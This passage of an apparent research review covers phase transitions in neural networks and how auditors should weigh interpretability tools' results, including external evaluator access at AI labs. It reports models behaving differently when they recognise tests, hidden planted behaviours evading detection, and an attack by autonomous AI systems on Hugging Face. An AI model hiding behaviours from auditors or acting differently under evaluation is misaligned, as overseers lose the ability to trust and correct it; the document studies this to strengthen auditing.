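The most thorough test concerns how much of the addition table a network needs to see. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* keeps the transformer fixed and treats the modulus *p* as the size of the system. The first sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251, with ten training shares and 50 random seeds for each combination. The order parameter is

*m* = log(variance along the five largest directions / variance along the rest),

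calculated from the network's activations on sums it did not train on. If five directions hold 80% of the variance, *m* is log 4, or about 1.39. This measure does not depend on test accuracy or on knowing the Fourier algorithm.

As *p* grew, the curves of *m* steepened around a similar training share. The researchers then calculated

*U* = 1 − ⟨*m*⁴⟩/(3⟨*m*²⟩²),

where the angle brackets are averages over seeds. Multiplying every *m* by the same factor leaves *U* unchanged, so curves for different sizes should cross at one point if there is a transition. They crossed near a training share of 0.39. In a second sweep, with six primes up to 397, they crossed near 0.42, and the spread of the crossings fell from 0.057 to 0.019.

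As the system grows, the peak in variation between seeds should level off in a crossover but keep growing at a continuous transition. A power law fitted the peaks much better than a levelling-off curve with the same number of parameters. This is good evidence against one simple kind of crossover, but the fit uses only one peak per prime.

The evidence only partly passes this test. The primes span less than a factor of ten, and the researchers could not obtain a reliable collapse or determine whether the transition is continuous or first-order. Each run was also limited to 40,000 steps of 512 sums. At a training share of 0.39, this allows about 18,700 passes through the data for *p* = 53 but only about 830 for *p* = 251. Some networks on the larger tables may have needed more time, and training them longer could have moved or sharpened the border.

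Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, instead compared networks of eight sizes. Wang measured avalanches in the gradients during training and found that the largest avalanche grows as *N*^*D*, where *N* is the network size. The exponent *D* rose from below 1 to above 1 as the networks began to generalize. If a network is made ten times larger, its largest avalanche grows about 6 times when *D* = 0.8 and about 16 times when *D* = 1.2. This transition happens at a point during training rather than at a border between finished networks.

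The two studies use different sizes and order parameters, so they may not describe the same transition. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) criticizes existing work on grokking for relying on isolated measurements like these without deriving the scaling from the network's internal representations.

Verma's comparison of three sizes has too little data to attempt a collapse for weight decay. In a separate experiment that pooled four arithmetic operations and two sizes, 7 of 40 networks generalized at a weight decay of 0.003 and all 40 did at 0.07, a 23-fold increase in weight decay. Pooling probably made the change look more gradual, because the estimated thresholds for the four operations differed. Among feedforward networks learning only addition, none of ten generalized at weight decays below 0.05, three did at 0.05, and all ten did at 0.07.

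The evidence on feature absorption in SAEs suggests that the transition is not sharp. When Zhang and colleagues compared their predicted boundary with trained SAEs, all four mismatches occurred in the largest families. If family size is treated as system size, the switch became less clean as the system grew, though four family sizes are too few to be sure.

The remaining cases have no published test of whether the change sharpens with size.

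### Jumps without a phase transition

Many researchers call any S-shaped curve a phase transition. Critics of developmental interpretability, which studies how structures form during training, object that an S-shape has simpler explanations. For example, a behaviour may need several parts that are useless on their own.

Suppose a network has two weights, *a* and *b*, and its output *y* = *ab* should equal 1. With the loss (1 − *y*)²/2 and equal starting weights, training in very small steps gives

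d*y*/d*t* = 2*y*(1 − *y*).

Each weight changes slowly while the other is small. Starting from *y* = 0.0001, the output takes about 3.5 units of time to reach 0.1 and another 2.2 to reach 0.9. Starting from 0.00000001, it takes about 8.1 units to reach 0.1, but the rise from there to 0.9 still takes 2.2. On a plot of the whole run, the second curve looks more abrupt, although only the starting point has changed. Critics suspect that induction heads form quickly for a similar reason.

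Supporters of developmental interpretability would still call this a dynamical transition, though they accept that its link to phase transitions in statistical physics is not obvious. Part of the dispute is therefore about words. Critics ask researchers to state whether they mean the shape of a curve or a particular mechanism.

A jump can also come from how performance is measured. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many abrupt gains in capabilities result from thresholded metrics such as accuracy (recounted in Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, 2023). Suppose an answer has ten words and counts as correct only if every word is right. If the chance of getting each word right rises steadily from 70% to 95%, the share of correct answers rises from 3% to 60%.

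Finite-size scaling does not always expose this problem. Plascencia's strictest criterion requires an SAE to recover all 256 features. If the SAE found each feature independently with a probability of 99.9%, it would recover all 256 features 77% of the time, but all 2,560 features only 8% of the time. As the number of features grows, smaller differences in single-feature recovery have a large effect on full recovery, so the full-recovery curve can steepen even if single-feature recovery changes smoothly. An average, such as the share of features recovered, avoids this effect.

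Chen and colleagues tested whether their choice of metric had produced the jumps in their study of how language models acquire syntax. They trained BERT models to fill in hidden words. During training, some attention heads began to link grammatically connected words, such as a verb and its object. The researchers measured this by using the strongest attention link to guess which word each word attaches to, and counting the correct guesses. The score spiked during a steep drop in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, and accuracy on a grammar test improved soon afterwards.

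Both jumps remained when Chen and colleagues replaced accuracy with continuous measures, such as the amount of attention on the correct word, so thresholded metrics do not explain them. The jumps also remained when the horizontal axis showed the size of the weights instead of the number of training steps.

Poor tuning might. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that abrupt changes may result from badly chosen hyperparameters and unstable optimization, and could vanish with a better architecture and optimizer. Their procedure for locating a jump also can't rule out a gradual change. It picks the step *t* that maximises

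[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)],

where *f* is the measured quantity and Δ a fixed number of steps. Even a gentle curve has such a step.

Chen and colleagues also penalized attention between grammatically connected words from the start of training and lifted the penalty at different steps. A brief penalty made the spike earlier and larger, while longer penalties delayed and weakened it until no clear spike remained. A change that is abrupt during training can therefore respond more gradually to a training setting, such as how long the penalty lasts.

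### Small transitions inside a smooth loss

Most large language models have a smooth loss curve, but supporters of developmental interpretability argue that it may hide many small transitions. If a model learned 1,000 skills, each at a different time, and each skill abruptly lowered the loss by 0.001, the total loss would fall by 1 in an almost smooth curve. Chen and colleagues also note that a smooth loss curve can hide abrupt gains in particular capabilities.

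Supporters expect transitions to range from large ones, such as the formation of induction heads, to small ones, such as the addition of one feature to a network's superposition. They concede that the approach could fail if most of the transitions relevant to safety are too small to detect with reasonable resources.

A smooth total can't confirm this view, because 1,000 skills that each improve gradually would produce the same curve. Researchers have to measure the components separately, and these don't always change abruptly. In Guo and colleagues' toy model, the gap between represented and missing features disappears when feature frequencies are very uneven. A model of any given width would have that gap if each feature appeared suddenly at its own critical width.

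### A change in the model and a change in the tool

Even if a phase transition in the model were proven, a tool's reliability might not jump at the same point. In the toy model, for example, a probe for a common feature could work equally well on both sides of the critical width, because the features missing below that width are mostly rare.

A tool can also fail at a definite point while the model changes smoothly. Suppose an activation contains one feature with strength *s*, and an SAE already has an atom of unit length along its direction. With an ideal encoder, the entry *z* for that atom minimises

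(*s* − *z*)² + λ*z*, with *z* ≥ 0,

so *z* = *s* − λ/2 when *s* is greater than λ/2, and zero otherwise. At λ = 0.2, the atom stops firing once the strength falls to 0.1. If a training setting slowly weakens the feature, a user who checks only whether the atom fires will see a sudden failure. The threshold belongs to the SAE, and lowering λ would move it.

None of the six cases measured both changes independently along the same sweep:

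- **Toy model of superposition:** Guo and colleagues measured the model but did not test a tool on it.
- **SAEs on planted features:** Plascencia measured the tool on synthetic activations, with no trained model behind them.
- **Grokking:** The finite-size test measured the model's activations but not the success of a tool.
- **Clock and pizza:** Zhong and colleagues classified networks across the whole sweep but compared the two explanations in detail on only a few of them.
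- **Vision transformers:** The abstract of *Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry* reports a threshold in how the SAE uses its atoms, but no separate measure of the networks' geometry.
- **Language models:** Szablewski and colleagues measured the tools' success and matched how often each behaviour appeared, but they had no independent measure of the internal change.

Outside the six cases, the image-classifier experiment by Chou and colleagues comes closest to testing whether the changes are abrupt. They measured the shape of the activations and the accuracy of probes as training became richer, but did not test whether the drop in accuracy was sharper in larger networks.

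Researchers could test both claims directly in the toy model, because they can read the fraction of represented features from its weights. They could train models with 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 features, of which 5, 20 and 80 are active on average. Guo and colleagues' formula predicts critical widths of about 26, 106 and 424. For each number of features, they would vary the width around the predicted value and train SAEs on the activations, with dictionary sizes proportional to the number of features.

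They would then calculate the share of represented features that the SAE recovers. If this share changes more sharply in larger systems and at the same relative width as the model's own transition, both claims hold. If it changes smoothly, or at a width that depends on the SAE's settings, the model's phase would be a poor guide to the tool's reliability.

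## What an audit can conclude from a tool's result

How much an auditor should be reassured when a tool finds nothing suspicious in a model depends on how often the tool detects a behaviour that is present. This rate can differ several-fold between training methods.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model hides some behaviour. The tool detects such a behaviour with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives the new probability as

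0.1(1 − *d*) / (0.1(1 − *d*) + 0.9).

Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 hide a behaviour. With a detection rate of 41.1%, the tool finds about 41 of them. The other 59 are among the 959 models with a clean result, so a clean result lowers the probability from 10% to 6.1%. Lower detection rates leave it closer to 10%:

| How the model acquired the behaviour | Detection rate | Probability after a clean result |
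|---|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% | 6.1% |
| Imitation of another model, average | 16.3% | 8.5% |
| Integrated preference training | 10.8% | 9.0% |

These success rates come from experiments with activation oracles by Szablewski and colleagues. They are only an illustration, because the models tested had about a billion parameters and harmless quirks, and the rates for a large commercial model could be quite different. For a clean result to lower the probability of a hidden behaviour from 10% to 1%, the tool would have to detect about 91% of such behaviours.

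### When the regime is unknown

An auditor who does not know the regime can average over the possibilities. If detection rates of 41.1% and 10.8% are equally likely to apply, the average is about 26%, and a clean result leaves a probability of 7.6%. This correctly summarizes what the auditor knows, but no model has a detection rate of 26%. If the auditor could identify the regime, the probability would be either 6.1% or 9.0%.

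A benchmark's average success rate also has to apply to the model under audit. The average depends on which models the designers included. If most of those models were easy to interpret, the average will overstate how well the tool works on a model trained in some other way.

The calculation also assumes that hidden behaviours are equally common in both regimes. They may not be, because the same kind of training could both produce unwanted behaviours and make them hard to read. Suppose the chance of a hidden behaviour is 15% in the hard regime and 5% in the easy one. The overall chance is still 10%, but the chance after a clean result is now 8.3% instead of 7.6%.

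A single average is most misleading when the auditor repeats a test. Consider a better tool that detects 95% of hidden behaviours in one regime and 5% in another, and suppose that the auditor is 90% sure the model is in the first. The average detection rate is 86%. The table compares the probability calculated from this average with the correct one, assuming that repeated tests are independent within each regime:

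| Clean results in a row | Using the 86% average | Using both regimes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.9% |

The second and third tests add little because a model with a hidden behaviour that passes the first test is probably in the regime where the tool fails. The auditor would do better to switch tools. After one clean result, a different tool that detects only 50% of behaviours in each regime would lower the probability of a hidden behaviour to 0.8%, which is lower than a second run of the 86% tool would bring it.

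### Why a confirmed finding depends less on the regime

How much an unconfirmed detection tells an auditor also depends on the regime, because real tools raise false alarms. Without false alarms, any detection would be conclusive in every regime. With a false-alarm rate of 6%, roughly the upper estimate for the oracles, a detection raises the probability that the tool's target is present from 10% to 43% when the detection rate is 41.1%, but only to 17% when it is 10.8%.

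However, an auditor with a specific lead can check it. The auditor could write prompts that should trigger the suspected behaviour, or remove the direction that the tool identified and see whether the behaviour stops. Suppose the check confirms 90% of true leads and 1% of false ones. A confirmed finding then has about a 99% chance of being true in the easier regime and 95% in the harder one. The gap between the regimes shrinks from 26 percentage points to 4 because most of the evidence comes from the check.

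A clean result offers no lead to follow up, so its value rests entirely on the detection rate.

Causal checks can also mislead, because adding a direction may produce behaviour the model would never show on its own. The most convincing confirmation is to see the behaviour in the unmodified model. Even then, the model might have other behaviours that the tool missed.

### Judging tools by what they achieve

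One response to these problems is to measure whether a tool helps with a task that matters and worry less about whether it finds the true features. Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted this approach during 2025, as Nanda explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team had aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely, but it now tests methods on proxy tasks, which have objective results and stand in for a safety goal that researchers cannot yet test directly.

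The team hopes to avoid repeating a problem from its work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It spent much of 2024 on them, measuring progress by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. It later realized that it did not know what a lower but nonzero error meant for an SAE's usefulness. It learned more from testing specific predictions, such as that probes built on SAEs would work better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. The team still considers SAEs useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but it gave them lower priority.

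The strongest evidence for this approach comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The researchers applied the tool to the model they wanted to assess and saw its behaviour change, so they did not need a theory of its training regime.

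The pragmatic answer to regime dependence is therefore to test the tool where it will be used, so that the measured success rate includes any effect of the regime. But this requires a task with a known answer, and an auditor searching for an unknown behaviour doesn't have one. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends games in which researchers give a model a hidden goal and others try to discover it. It also warns that model organisms are artificial, so researchers may end up studying quirks that don't generalize. Szablewski and colleagues' results make this warning more specific, since the same tool can succeed or fail at such a game depending on how researchers planted the behaviour. A pragmatic team could plant each behaviour in several ways and report a separate success rate for each method.

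Proxy tasks can also become targets. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss real strategic deception. Lindsey agrees that objective tasks are useful for checking a finding at the end, but is wary of letting them steer the research. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post objected more broadly that researchers can rarely say in advance how an important breakthrough will be useful, so a focus on measurable impact may discourage the work that leads to one. The team accepts that this might be true and that part of the field should pursue basic science, but thinks too many researchers already prefer it.

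### Seeking guarantees from physics

A theory could in principle predict a tool's reliability in regimes where nobody has tested it. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes building such a theory from renormalisation, the method physicists use to work out which small details of a system affect its large-scale behaviour.

For example, in a row of tiny magnets, each magnet points up or down and tends to align with its neighbours. Suppose the correlation between neighbours is 0.9, where 1 means they always agree and 0 means they are independent. If we average over every second magnet and keep the rest, the new neighbours were originally two places apart, so their correlation is 0.9², or 0.81. Repeating the step gives about 0.66, 0.43 and 0.19. After enough steps, the remaining magnets are almost independent, so the interaction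 between neighbours hardly matters at large scales. Physicists call an interaction "irrelevant" if it fades in this way and "relevant" if it grows.

Greenspan and colleagues want to sort the contents of a neural network in a similar way. They distinguish two limits on resolution. The network learns the structure of its data only down to some level of detail, and the user of an interpretability tool sets a second limit through choices such as the size of an SAE's dictionary. A larger SAE may split a "scientist" feature into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. The tool's resolution should not be finer than the network's, or the extra features may not correspond to anything the network has learned.

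In this account, width, learning rate and dataset size are control parameters that select broad regimes, such as lazy and rich training. With a successful theory, an auditor could predict how the network's resolution changes between regimes and adjust the tool accordingly. The auditor could also bound how much the discarded details could affect the result. The formula for the critical width in the toy model of superposition is a small example, because it can be used to predict, before anyone trains an SAE, the settings at which features will be missing.

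Some of the same researchers work on a wider programme, Physics Inspired Ambitious Mechanistic Interpretability (PIAMI), at Principles of Intelligence. The programme aims for statistical guarantees that hold with high confidence as models grow. Its projects include SAEs with a built-in hierarchy and synthetic datasets whose structure is realistic but known. These datasets would let researchers test a theory's predictions about a tool before applying it to a language model.

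This is still a research agenda, and auditors cannot yet use it to certify a result. Greenspan and colleagues do not claim that modern networks satisfy the strict conditions of renormalisation in physics, and they acknowledge that the work may produce diagnostics instead of guarantees. Even in the toy model, the simple formula for the critical width fails when the distribution of feature strengths changes.

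Renormalisation usually keeps the details that affect averages. A hidden behaviour that responds to one rare phrase may have almost no effect on any average over ordinary text, so a method that discards small effects could discard the behaviour the auditor is looking for. A guarantee would help only if it covered rare inputs as well as typical ones. Greenspan and colleagues say that every such method has to answer the question of which measurable signals correspond to safety.

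### Making training part of the analysis

While training a model, developers could also measure, and perhaps influence, how well a tool will work on it. This follows from Biderman and colleagues' argument that researchers should aim to predict and shape a finished model's properties. Developers already control the training settings and can save checkpoints, so they could record signs of the regime that are impossible to reconstruct afterwards.

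A developer could also measure the detection rate directly. It would copy a checkpoint partway through training, add a harmless quirk to about 1% of the copy's remaining training data, finish training the copy, and ask auditors to find the quirk. Because the copy goes through nearly the same training as the real model, the auditors' success rate should apply better to behaviours that arise at that stage than a rate from a separate benchmark would.

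Suppose auditors find 8 of 20 such quirks. The estimated detection rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 64%. If a model has a 10% chance of hiding a similar behaviour, a clean result would lower that chance to between about 4% and 8%. This modest conclusion rests on evidence about the right kind of model, but it assumes that the natural behaviour resembles the planted ones. Repeating the last part of training for a large model would also be expensive.

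Checkpoints would also let auditors compare the model with earlier versions of itself, which helped most of the tools that Szablewski and colleagues tested.

If developers start choosing training settings to make models more interpretable, they should prefer settings under which auditors find more of the planted quirks. Preferring settings that produce clean results could favour models whose behaviours the tool can't detect. Judging settings by the quirks found would avoid this problem, at least for behaviours like those quirks.

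### What outside auditors can see

All of this is easier for a developer than for an outside auditor, who sees only what the developer allows. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version through an API. Such an API normally returns a model's text but not its activations or weights, which most interpretability tools need.

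Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that evaluators also need to see earlier stages of development. The paper's main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the AI company Hugging Face. According to Apollo Research, the problem arose long before there was a final checkpoint to test.

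Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require some redactions.

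Anthropic gives training information as an example of what it cannot publish, and presents deep access for evaluators as the alternative to publishing it. This suggests that METR can see at least some of that information. But neither Amodei's proposal nor Anthropic's explanation specifically promises access to hyperparameters or intermediate checkpoints.

Redactions may limit what the public learns about a model's regime. METR could state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster, which could easily include training settings.

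Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that such access is real oversight. He argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to Anthropic, which could withdraw METR's authority at any time. These objections apply even if METR can see every checkpoint.

OpenAI's arrangements, announced on 16 November 2026, mention checkpoints explicitly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's description of the access, which can include checkpoints, source code, training data and technical documentation, depending on what each assessment needs. The four assessors have different tasks:

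| Assessor | Task | Access to training material |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions during training |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sampling from relevant checkpoints, and transcripts from the run |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs with interpretability tools | Model internals |
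| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs |

None of these descriptions mentions hyperparameters such as weight decay or learning rate, although source code and technical documentation would normally contain them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists no checkpoints, but Transluce can ask for more access and will report which requests OpenAI refuses. Transluce says its six-week pilot is not comparable to employee-level access.

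Checkpoints are of limited use to an assessor who can generate text from them but can't see their weights or activations. Goodfire is the assessor most likely to have access to weights and activations, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. It also plans to publish findings as the work progresses.

METR's assessment covers reinforcement learning, in which an already trained language model learns further from rewards. Checkpoints from that stage could help auditors study behaviours that arise during it. Auditors would learn much less from them about a regime that width or weight decay established during the original training.

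Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) focus on contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Talking to employees could help assessors identify a regime, because an engineer may remember a failed run or a changed setting that an assessor would not think to ask about. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

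An auditor who cannot publish a model's training settings might still be able to publish a detection rate, stating how many behaviours researchers planted, broadly how they planted them, and how many the tool found. Readers could then repeat the calculation with their own prior probability, without learning how to train a competing model.
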